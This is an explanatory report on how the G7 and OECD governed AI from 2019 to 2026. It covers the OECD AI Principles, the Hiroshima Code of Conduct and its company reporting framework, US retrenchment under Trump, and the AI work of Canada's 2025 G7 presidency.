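# Who led AI governance in the G7 and OECD after the United States stepped back in 2025

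## How the G7 and OECD governed AI before 2025, and what the United States contributed

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are two groups of mostly rich democracies. Between 2019 and 2024 they wrote a series of voluntary international rules for artificial intelligence. Rule-making by a small group of selected states, rather than by a body open to all states such as the United Nations, is called club-based governance. The United States belonged to both groups throughout this period, and most of the companies the rules addressed were American. From January 2025 the United States gave international bodies less money and political backing, a change often called US retrenchment, but it remained in both the G7 and the OECD. Whether other governments took over the AI work depends on what that work was and how much of it the United States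 had done.

### How the two clubs decide

The G7 began in November 1975, when the leaders of France, the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, Japan and Italy met at Rambouillet, near Paris, to coordinate economic policy after the first oil crisis. Canada joined a year later. The European Union also takes part but is not one of the seven. The presidency rotates every year in the order France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada, according to *The G7*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan therefore held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. The leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, prepare each summit.

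The G7 has no secretariat or written procedure, and according to *About G7*, an online guide to the group, it usually decides by consensus. Its decisions are not legally binding, but the German Federal Ministry of Health explains in *The Group of Seven* that other countries and organisations take notice of them because of the members' combined economic and political power. The lack of staff makes the presidency unusually important, since its holder chooses the priorities and runs the meetings. It also makes G7 projects fragile, because a new chair with new interests takes over every January, so work that takes several years needs to be based in another organisation.

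The OECD has been that home for AI. Twenty governments, including the United States, signed its founding treaty in Paris in 1960, and its permanent secretariat there now has more than 3,500 people, who serve a Council of all the members and over 300 committees. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) gives each member one vote and requires the mutual agreement of all members for decisions and recommendations. A member can therefore block a text by objecting, but if it abstains, the text goes ahead and applies to all the others. So a government that loses interest in the OECD's work on AI does it far less harm than one that stays and objects. The treaty also forbids the staff to take instructions from any single government, and a member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice.

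Governments had practical reasons to take up AI in groups this small. In *Shaping Global AI Governance*, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out that most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so agreement among a few governments can spare those companies the cost of complying with several overlapping sets of rules. CSIS also thought that a shared commitment to democracy made it easier to go beyond safety into human rights and the rule of law. Alexander (2019), of the US Commerce Department, similarly argued in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* that the OECD was a good place to promote what she called "a pro-innovation agenda," because its members shared democratic values and an interest in innovation, and its staff had expertise.

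The drawback of working through the G7 and OECD is that China belongs to neither. It did sign the declaration of the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a less formal meeting that included a wider range of countries. For G7 or OECD rules to spread further, non-members have to be persuaded to adopt them after the members have agreed on the text.

### The OECD AI Principles and GPAI, 2019 to 2024

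On 22 May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD AI Principles, the first standard on AI agreed between governments. They were the OECD's 36 members at the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. More than 50 experts from governments, companies and civil society had worked on the draft. The four-page text has five principles for AI systems, on matters such as human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for public policy. It is not binding, but a similar OECD text has influenced law. The European Union drew on the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines when it wrote its data protection law, according to *Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence* (National Observer, 2019). Only a month after the AI Principles were adopted, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles based on them.

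The first Trump administration helped write the principles, although it was pulling away from other international agreements at the time. Anne Carblanc, then head of digital economic policy at the OECD, told National Observer that American officials had made compromises throughout the negotiation. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, announced American support in Paris. According to Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles*, he tied the principles to the administration's preference for "flexible, light touch" policy. An OECD official said that Washington wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that the Europeans were becoming the world's rule-setters.

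The administration was slower to accept the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). GPAI grew out of a Canadian and French proposal in late 2018 for an international panel of AI experts, modeled on the UN's climate panel. The White House at first refused to join because it feared damage to American technology firms, even though the partnership would have no power to regulate. The Next Web reported in *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) that the United States did not join until May 2020, the last G7 member to do so, and gave China as its reason. The United States held the G7 presidency that year, and *Artificial intelligence can serve democracy* (2020), an opinion article that the White House republished, presented the launch as a project of that presidency.

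GPAI started with fifteen members, including India, Mexico and Singapore. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, it combined with the OECD in a single partnership of 44 countries (OECD, 2024), all taking part on an equal footing. According to *About our work, partnerships and governance*, a plenary of members meets twice a year to approve the work programme, existing members admit new ones by consensus, and new members pay €20,000 a year. The merger gave OECD staff a standing audience that included non-OECD countries such as Brazil, India, Senegal and Serbia.

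### The Hiroshima Process and its Code of Conduct

The G7's own AI work took shape in 2023, as generative AI spread. Leaders meeting in Hiroshima that May, under Japan's presidency, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Digital ministers endorsed its four-part results on 1 December: a background report by the OECD, twelve guiding principles for everyone who makes or uses advanced AI, a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop it, and joint projects on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content. The process took six and a half months, which is quick for an international text and would have been hard to match in a body of nearly 200 states.

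The Code of Conduct, which the European Commission published on 30 October as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), contains most of the substance in eleven voluntary actions. The first and longest is to find and reduce risks before and after release, using testers from inside and outside the company. The G7's full text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists dangers to test for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also watch for misuse after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and disclose how they govern risk. They should protect their model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), mark AI-generated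 content where technically feasible, and fund safety research. The remaining actions are to direct AI at problems such as climate and health, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Each jurisdiction may carry out the Code's actions in its own way. This let governments with very different plans sign the same document. The European Commission regarded the Code as an international complement to the binding AI Act that the EU was then finishing, while the United States had no comparable law (*Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles*, 2023).

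Although Japan led the process, much of the Code resembles promises that the White House had already obtained at home. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarised in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) as security testing, protection of model weights, watermarks, and public reports on each system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. All four reappear in the Code, the last in almost the same words. The U.S. State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) says that the United States had "internationalized and expanded" the company commitments through the G7. This is the U.S. government's own, flattering account, but the overlap in wording supports it.

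The G7 had promised in the Code to develop ways of monitoring it, and Italy took this up as chair in 2024. In March, G7 ministers meeting in Verona and Trento agreed to develop tools for tracking how organisations apply the Code, according to Japan's Digital Agency in *Results of G7 Industry, Technology and Digital Ministerial Meeting*. The G7's digital working group then asked the OECD to design one. Japan meanwhile sought support outside the G7. On 2 May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for governments that back the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members.

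The OECD piloted a draft questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations took part, from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published by the UK government, lists none from France or Italy, even though Italy chaired the G7 at the time. The participants included developers of advanced AI, global technology companies, start-ups, universities, and firms that sell compliance checks and audits. G7 members received the results on 18 September. The plan for the rest of the year was to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, cut duplication, build an online form and design a brand for organisations that submit reports.

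### How the reporting framework works

The finished questionnaire was launched on 7 February 2025, eighteen days after Donald Trump returned to office, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. An organisation may submit a response if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country, or another country that has signed up to the OECD's AI Principles. Companies based in China therefore cannot take part.

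The original form has 39 questions under seven themes, which *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists as risk identification and evaluation; risk management and information security; public reporting on AI systems; internal governance and incident handling; ways of marking AI-generated content; research and investment in safety; and the advancement of human and global interests. Organisations must answer every question, but they can answer that it does not apply to them. Reports have no page limit or fixed format. A company can write about a single model or about its policies as a whole, which makes the scheme easy to join but, as Bogen and colleagues found, makes the reports hard to compare. Many questions are in effect about whether an organisation does a certain thing, and a general yes is enough to answer them.

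The OECD publishes each report in full. Organisations must attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and must file again at least every twelve months to stay on the list. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are correct. A place on the list does not mean that the OECD endorses the organisation or certifies that it follows the Code.

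The only sanction is that the OECD may remove an organisation that files late, ignores a request for more information, gives false information, or acts contrary to its own report. But there is no routine check of a report's substance, so evidence that one is false would probably have to come from an outside source, such as a journalist, a researcher or a former employee. These rules still stood in June 2026, after the OECD had revised the questionnaire. The framework therefore produces a public statement that others can later hold against a company. That has some value, but how much depends heavily on whether the companies with the most advanced models choose to file.

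### Four jobs of leadership, and Washington's share in each

Leading AI governance in groups like the G7 and OECD involves four separate jobs. Before 2025 no single government did all four, and the American share of the work varied a good deal by job.

Setting the agenda means deciding what the group works on and getting proposals into an agreed text. The chair has the formal power to do this in the G7, and most AI initiatives came from governments other than the United States. Canada and France proposed GPAI, Japan began the Hiroshima Process, and Italy oversaw the work on monitoring. The United States had more influence over the content of agreements. It helped negotiate the 2019 principles, and in 2023 it brought a list of company commitments that the others could build on.

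Member states provide most of the money for the OECD, including its secretariat, through assessed contributions, which each state owes under an agreed formula, and voluntary contributions, which are usually for a named project. The United States, which has by far the largest economy in the organisation, owes the largest assessed contribution. The G7 has no budget of this kind, so any lasting work it hands to the OECD relies on OECD funds or on a government willing to sponsor it. The website for the Hiroshima reports credits Italy's 2024 G7 presidency as a supporter, though this may refer to political rather than financial support.

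In the third job, bringing in companies, the United States had an advantage that no other member could copy. Eight more firms joined the White House commitments in September 2023, bringing the total to fifteen, and only one was based abroad. A list drawn up in Washington would naturally lean American, but this one included the best-known developers of the day. Courts can't enforce a voluntary code, and a company's own government is best placed to press it to join, because it can regulate the company, buy from it or summon its chief executive. That October, Inflection, one of the original seven signatories, welcomed both the G7 Code and President Biden's executive order on AI in a single public statement.

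The last job, winning the agreement of other governments inside and outside the G7, was shared between the United States and Japan. The Biden administration consulted twenty governments about the company commitments, including Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. According to the White House fact sheet that HSToday reprinted, it wanted the commitments to support Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process. In May 2024 the State Department was still trying to persuade more countries and companies outside the G7 to accept the Code, while Japan gathered the Friends Group. Another government could take over this canvassing, but G7 statements require consensus, so a new leader would still need Washington's consent.

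## 2025: Washington steps back while companies file the first Hiroshima reports

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Within a month he had replaced American AI policy, ordered a review of the country's membership in international organisations, and sent his vice president, JD Vance, to an AI summit in Paris whose declaration the United States did not sign. The OECD opened the Hiroshima Process's reporting framework on 7 February. By the end of April, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce had filed public reports under it. The largest American developers were thus joining a G7 scheme while their government was losing interest in such schemes.

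### The January and February orders

On 23 January, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump said existing policies held back American innovation, and he wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, the same day as the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. Officials now had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

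The order does not mention the G7, the OECD or the Hiroshima Process. The Code had no force in American law, so there was nothing in it to repeal. But the Biden administration had treated the Code as the international counterpart to its domestic policy towards AI companies, much of which was now gone or under review.

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14199* (February 2025) covered international organisations in general but dealt mostly with the United Nations. Trump complained that some UN bodies had drifted from their mission, worked against American interests, attacked American allies and spread antisemitism. He ended US participation in the UN Human Rights Council, barred payments to UNRWA (the agency for Palestinian refugees) and ordered a 90-day review of US membership in UNESCO (the UN's education and culture agency).

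One clause went much further, giving the secretary of state 180 days to review every intergovernmental organisation the United States belongs to and supports, and every treaty it has signed, and to recommend which ones to leave. That description fits the OECD, although the order does not name it, but hardly fits the G7, which is an informal group. The 180 days ran out in early August, and *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations* (Cogan, 2025) reports that the administration had still not announced the outcome in November. In January 2026 the United States withdrew from 66 organisations, but not from the OECD. Until then, OECD staff had run almost the whole first year of the reporting framework without knowing whether the organisation's largest member would stay.

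### Two refusals in Paris

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February, the third and by far the largest in the series that began at Bletchley Park. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, while the British had capped attendance at 100 people. At the end of the summit, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a short statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

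A British government spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the harder questions about national security, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. The government agreed with much of the text, and it signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The trade association UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain may have both objected to the text and wanted to please Washington, but its stated objection, that the text was too thin, fits poorly with a wish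 to please an administration that disliked international rules.

The United States gave no official reason. Reuters reported that day that it had not immediately explained its decision, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, later wrote that it had declined to. CSIS heard that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but it fits what American diplomats did elsewhere. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada ties the summit's work to progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. According to Cogan, US representatives in several UN bodies forced votes on routine texts in the following months because they mentioned those goals, climate change or diversity. They usually lost, with only one or two countries voting with them. The United States may therefore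 have refused the Paris statement as much because of these terms as because of anything it said about AI.

Vance's speech is the closest thing on record to an explanation. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that he told the delegates, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," rather than AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and he attacked the EU's online content and data protection laws by name. But *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (Nextgov, 2025) also quotes him as saying that "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. The voluntary Hiroshima Code comes close to what he was asking for, and nothing in his argument required the United States to oppose it.

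The Paris summit was also not a G7 or OECD meeting, and refusing to sign its declaration did not affect American membership in either. If anything, the summit made the established bodies more appealing to some of the other participants. European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and focusing on existing commitments, including GPAI, the partnership that had merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

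### What the United States left and what it kept

Trump first moved against the OECD on his first day back in office, over tax rather than AI. The Biden administration had supported an OECD agreement on taxing multinational companies, one of the organisation's main projects. Trump's memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), instructed officials to tell the OECD that the Biden administration's commitments had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted them. He addressed it to three officials, including the American permanent representative to the OECD.

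| Body or agreement | What the United States did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Announced its withdrawal in January |
| UN Human Rights Council | Stopped taking part in February |
| UNRWA | Cut off funding in February |
| UNESCO | Ordered a review in February and announced its withdrawal in July |
| OECD tax agreement | Declared in January that it had no force in the United States |
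| Paris statement on AI | Did not sign in February |
| OECD | Kept its seat, but asked Congress for no money for its dues in the 2026 budget |
| G7 | Kept its seat |

Cogan, who is sharply critical of the administration, still found that withdrawals had been "the exception thus far". In his account, the administration preferred to remake organisations it thought might be useful, mainly by withholding money until they dropped programmes it disliked. For the OECD this is perhaps worse than departure, because it is much harder to plan around a member that keeps its vote, may not pay, and has not yet decided what it wants than around one that has left.

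### The launch and the question of who had pledged

When the OECD (2025) announced the reporting framework on 7 February, it quoted only its own secretary-general, Mathias Cormann. The French government was its partner for the launch event (OECD, *Launch of the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2025). The announcement includes no statement from an American official, and neither of Trump's two executive orders addresses the framework. Seven months later, the OECD's press release on the first results, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, included an endorsement from a Microsoft executive, Amanda Craig, but again none from a government.

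Judging by the public record around the launch, Washington ignored the framework, but that conclusion is tentative. The administration was eighteen days old and may not have formed a view on a questionnaire, or officials may have given one in private or somewhere less prominent. Because the framework carried the G7's name and the G7 works by consensus, the lack of public objection from Washington let the OECD go on presenting it as a project of all seven governments.

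The OECD said thirteen companies had "already pledged" to file. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The OECD gave no dates, so it is unclear which companies pledged before Biden left office on 20 January and which pledged in the eighteen days after.

Good circumstantial evidence suggests that most of the American companies were committed before the change of president. The trial of the questionnaire ended in September 2024, and the OECD published its report on the trial on 23 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The working paper *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists the seventeen organisations that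 helped shape the framework. They include five of the six American companies, all but Salesforce, with Amazon represented by its cloud business.

The date of the pledges matters less than it might seem, however. The OECD did not open the form until 7 February, so every American company that filed did so under Trump. Any of the six could have dropped out quietly, with or without citing the new policy, but none did.

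### Who filed and who did not

The deadline for the first batch was 15 April, and the OECD published 19 reports at the end of the month. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists twelve of the thirteen companies that had pledged. Amazon, the thirteenth, filed later in the year. By late November the total had reached 24, according to a January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round.

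The study's annex lists the country, size and page count of each of the 24 reports. Japanese organisations filed nine, the most of any country, as one might expect given that their government had started the process. American organisations filed seven, Canadian and German ones two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. The American reports average 28 pages, against 15 for the Japanese ones, and make up 198 of the 500 pages. They also include almost everything filed by the developers of the most capable models.

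No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom appears in the annex, although Italy oversaw the framework's design and France helped to launch it. The French developer Mistral AI and the Italian companies iGenius and Leonardo helped to shape the questionnaire but did not fill it in. Meta, which had worked on the framework and signed the White House commitments in 2023, did not fill it in either. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the seventeen organisations that contributed to the design submitted a report. Elon Musk's xAI, another large American developer, is also absent from the annex.

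The total number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how well the scheme was doing. The 24 reports include one from a preparatory school in South Korea and three from organisations with fewer than ten employees. The public would learn more about advanced AI from one more report by OpenAI or Meta than from ten more by consultancies, and the G7 wrote the Code for large developers.

### Why companies took part

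If Washington was not pressing American companies to file, they must have had other reasons. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), presented in July, draws on interviews about why companies filed with eleven of the first nineteen organisations: seven Japanese companies, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Anthropic had joined the framework by July. The interviews took place online in April and May and lasted 30 to 45 minutes each, usually with one or two of the people who had drafted the company's report, speaking anonymously and for themselves. On 3 June most of the interviewees met Japanese officials and academics at the University of Tokyo to discuss the findings.

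The companies wrote their reports for different readers. Some wanted to show the G7 and the OECD that they were following emerging international norms. Others wrote for national ministries and regulators, hoping to influence new laws or show that they were ready for them. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote for their customers, who ask about testing and risk before signing a contract, and others wrote for the general public, shareholders and job applicants. Many interviewees also valued the reporting process because departments that seldom talked to one another had to agree on who was responsible for what.

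None of these motives depends on the US government, since a company that sells in Japan and Europe has reasons to reassure people there whoever is president. But Ema and colleagues do not break the answers down by country, so it is a guess that the American interviewees shared the general pattern. The setting was also friendly. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who had been the driving force behind the Hiroshima Process, opened the June meeting, and by July Ema listed Japan's AI Safety Institute among her affiliations. The eight organisations that the team could not interview at first, most of them small, might have been less enthusiastic.

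Filing also took little work for some companies. Several interviewees said they had mainly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect new data and prepare new documents. Japanese companies in particular struggled to explain the exercise to their own departments, and the deadline came soon after the Japanese financial year ended in March. The leading American developers were already publishing safety policies and technical descriptions of their models, so a report was probably little extra work for them, and filing one is weak evidence of deep commitment to the G7.

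Companies also received little public reward for reporting. Several interviewees complained that people inside and outside their companies did not understand what the framework was for. One thought the framework would become a powerful incentive if shareholders and large investors began to care about it, but they did not in mid-2025.

### What the reports contain

In September 2025, the OECD published Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which analysed the first 20 reports theme by theme. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* sets out their ten main findings. Many organisations attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming, and used other AI tools to help. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Large technology companies generally had more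 advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole. A few organisations were looking at security problems that might come with artificial general intelligence.

Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few beyond the larger companies were trying watermarks or digital signatures to make AI-generated content traceable. Companies with consumer products published documents about their models, while those selling to businesses disclosed most information in contracts that the public cannot read. Organisations often worked with universities and governments, but less often with civil society groups.

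These findings are based on what organisations wrote, which the OECD does not check. The gap between large and small companies, for instance, could reflect differences in safety work or in the number of staff available to describe it. The OECD also designed and runs the framework, and its conclusion that the reports signal a "cultural shift" towards openness is generous, given that only 20 organisations reported and all of them volunteered.

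Bogen and colleagues were more critical and drew on more evidence. They read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, people at large companies and people in civil society. They found survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the sample is not representative. Even in this interested group, about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

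Their reading of the reports shows how differently organisations understood the task. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI, six wrote mainly as users of other people's systems, and ten took some other approach. Microsoft's report runs to 60 pages. Anthropic's ten-page report is less than half as long as the one from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees.

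A report's length doesn't show how candid it is, but the study also found that some developers of large general-purpose models, which face the closest public scrutiny and have the most staff to spare, relied heavily on policies they had published elsewhere and were vague about how those policies work in practice. About a third of all reports made extensive use of links. This should worry the G7 because a company can rewrite or delete a linked page at any time, and then the report no longer records what the company was doing in 2025.

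Most organisations also failed to separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described red teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores, so readers can't tell whether it worked. They tended to confirm that they had a privacy policy but said little about how they remove personal details from training data. These gaps were partly due to the many yes-or-no questions.

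Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. The study discloses both facts. These ties do not seem to have softened its criticism, but they are a reason to be more cautious about its favourable overall conclusion that the framework can become an important advance in international governance.

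### Is an unverified record worth having?

A sceptic could dismiss the first round for these reasons. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that observers may come to see the reports as another compliance effort or a public relations exercise.

Defenders of the reports argue that a common public record is useful even before anyone verifies it. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued when the September analysis came out that voluntary reporting gives companies common reference points, spreads good practice and makes rules less fragmented. Ema and colleagues go further and describe the reports as public goods. They think a company deserves credit for publishing, however its report compares with a competitor's. Bogen and colleagues add that even a general answer can help a business customer choose a supplier or show a researcher which risks a company puts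 first.

The word "public" in this defence is easier to justify than "common". Every organisation was asked the same 39 questions, and the answers are published together on one website, so anyone can see gaps such as the several sections that TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked as not applicable. If a claim turns out to be false, readers can tell which company made it. But the reports do not show whether Google tests its models more thoroughly than OpenAI. The gain was probably greatest for smaller organisations, which had published little before and tended to answer the questions directly, and smallest for the frontier developers, whose reports mostly collected information that was already available.

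Companies firmly opposed ranking the reports, the most obvious way to make them more comparable. At the June meeting in Tokyo, Ema and colleagues showed a set of criteria and a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly, fearing that ranking would punish honest companies and drive others away. The researchers came to agree, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. The argument has some merit because any company can leave the scheme, but Bogen and colleagues point out that firms may resist closer comparison because it could expose their weaknesses.

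Both research teams looked for ways to make false or empty reports less likely without ranking companies. Bogen and colleagues want organisations to name any outside auditor and state which parts of the report the auditor checked and what they found. They also suggest that governments could favour companies with good reports when buying AI systems or funding research. In their July presentation, Ema and colleagues proposed that AI safety institutes and the OECD help companies write accurate reports, that government agencies and courts act against deceptive ones, and that journalists, academics and customers look out for false claims.

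How carefully companies report depends largely on governments. Japan or Canada can reward a supplier that files a careful report, but Washington has by far the most leverage over OpenAI and Google, and in 2025 it showed no sign of wanting to use that leverage to get better reports.

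## Canada's G7 presidency in 2025

Canada chaired the G7 in 2025, Donald Trump's first year back in office, with Mark Carney as prime minister from March. Any joint text on AI needed the consent of the United States, which had withheld it at the Paris summit in February. Canada secured it for two texts, one from the leaders' meeting in Kananaskis, Alberta, in June and one from the digital ministers' meeting in Montreal in December. Both mainly promote the use of AI by firms and governments. They continue the Hiroshima Process but place almost no new demands on the companies that build the most advanced systems.

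### The Kananaskis commitments and what came of them

In their *Statement on AI for Prosperity* of 17 June 2025, the G7 leaders promised to use more AI in public services, help small and medium-sized firms adopt it, meet the energy needs of data centres, and improve access to AI in developing countries. An annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, gives more detail on the plans for small and medium-sized firms. The statement's only deadline is the end of 2025, for a work plan on energy, and it specifies no funding amounts.

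Canada separately announced its own AI funding, which the Prime Minister put at up to C$185.6 million. In his list of projects, C$174 million of this, about 94 percent, goes to increasing the use of AI by small firms in Canada. Most of the money behind the G7 statement was therefore for domestic industrial policy.

| Commitment | Canadian money | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help small firms adopt AI | C$174 million over three years | None | An adoption blueprint and a toolkit, both out by December 2025 |
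| Expand exchanges of skilled workers | None named | None | A call for proposals planned for 2026 |
| Run a "GovAI Grand Challenge" for public services | Up to C$100,000 | None | Seven winners in March 2026 |
| Set up a network of government AI experts, a roadmap and a catalogue of shareable tools | None named | None | Network launched in 2025, roadmap and directory out in March 2026 |
| Write a work plan on AI and energy | Up to C$10 million over four years, plus C$145,000 for the International Energy Agency | End of 2025 | Ministers agreed on the plan on 30 October 2025 |
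| Widen access in developing countries | C$1.5 million over four years, added to an existing C$16 million programme | None | No new commitment in the Montreal declaration |

G7 energy ministers completed the *Energy and AI Work Plan* (2025) two months before their deadline, and Australia, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it. Most of its eight points are about sharing good practice, working with industry and encouraging voluntary measurement of the energy that AI models use. The plan contains no targets or funding, and it repeatedly leaves members free to follow their "domestic priorities". It notes the critical role of baseload and backup power but never mentions climate change, emissions or renewable energy.

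The blueprint for small firms came out at the Montreal meeting. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, describes it as offering case studies and policies that governments "can choose to implement". The page also lists what each member was doing to carry out the roadmap, much of which had begun before Kananaskis. The United Kingdom listed an action plan from January 2025, and Germany listed spending since 2018. The United States could sign up to the roadmap without changing what it was doing. Its entry cites the administration's AI Action Plan, its executive orders on data centres and other subjects, and its policy of exporting American AI technology.

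The work on AI in government produced the most visible results, though on a very small scale. In the G7 GovAI Grand Challenge, teams had two weeks in late 2025 to propose tools for public-sector problems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat announced seven winners on 16 March 2026 in *Innovators Selected to Receive G7 GovAI Grand Challenge Funding*. Their ideas included simpler government forms and closer monitoring of infrastructure. Each winner could receive up to C$10,000, for a total of at most C$70,000.

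The Secretariat reported more than 100 entries from across the G7 and the EU. MPAC's *2026 AI Roundtable* (2026), the notes of a later meeting in Ontario, gives a total of 152, most of them from Canada. Dawn Hall, who presented the results there, said that the short entry window, time differences and limited advertising in other G7 languages may have kept people away. The exercise was meant to help countries reuse each other's tools, but she explained that different laws and ways of collecting data make this hard.

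Canada published the promised roadmap for spreading successful projects on 30 March 2026, according to the catalogue entry for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Roadmap to scale AI projects in the public sector* (2026). The catalogue of shareable tools, the Government of Canada's *G7 AI Solution Directory*, followed a day later. It was a page of links to lists kept by Canada, the EU, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, with the French list still under development. It linked to no lists from the United States or Japan.

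Canada deserves some credit for finishing the work after France had taken over the presidency. But Canada also convened and chaired the network of experts behind these projects, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 GovAI Grand Challenge*. In practice, this was a Canadian programme in which the other members took part to varying degrees.

### How the texts treated the Hiroshima Process

The Kananaskis statement mentions the Hiroshima Process twice in the main text and three times in the annex. Leaders said they would draw on its results to build trust in AI and would keep their work with small firms in line with it. They named the Friends Group among the initiatives that could help developing countries. Their only promise about the reporting framework was to "raise awareness" of it.

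The Code of Conduct deals with the dangers of advanced AI, but at Kananaskis the G7 used it mainly to reassure small firms thinking of buying AI products. The two aims are compatible, but a buyer's confidence in ordinary software has little to do with whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

Ministers in Montreal went slightly further. The G7's *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* of 9 December 2025 recognises the reporting framework's role in accountability and transparency and notes the interest in its "continued uptake". It also encourages the OECD to write guidance to help people understand the published reports. That was a sensible response to companies' complaints that few people knew what the framework was for, but the ministers offered the OECD no money to write the guidance and did not call on any company to file. Canada says that its presidency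 supported uptake of the framework, although only two Canadian organisations had filed by late November.

The declaration matters mainly because the United States agreed to it. Washington had apparently said nothing when the reporting framework was launched, but it sent Michael Kratsios, now director of the White House science and technology office, and a Commerce Department under secretary to Montreal, as a photograph published by the Bulgarian news agency BTA (2025) shows. The Trump administration then agreed to favourable wording about the framework, which suggests that it did not object to it. Canada secured a mild endorsement of the Hiroshima Process but no new mandate to extend it.

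### Keeping the G7 together, and at what price

Canada may have kept the G7 working on AI by choosing subjects the United States would accept, or it may have given up the group's leadership on AI risk so that every member would sign. The wording of the texts gives some support to both readings, which partly describe the same compromise.

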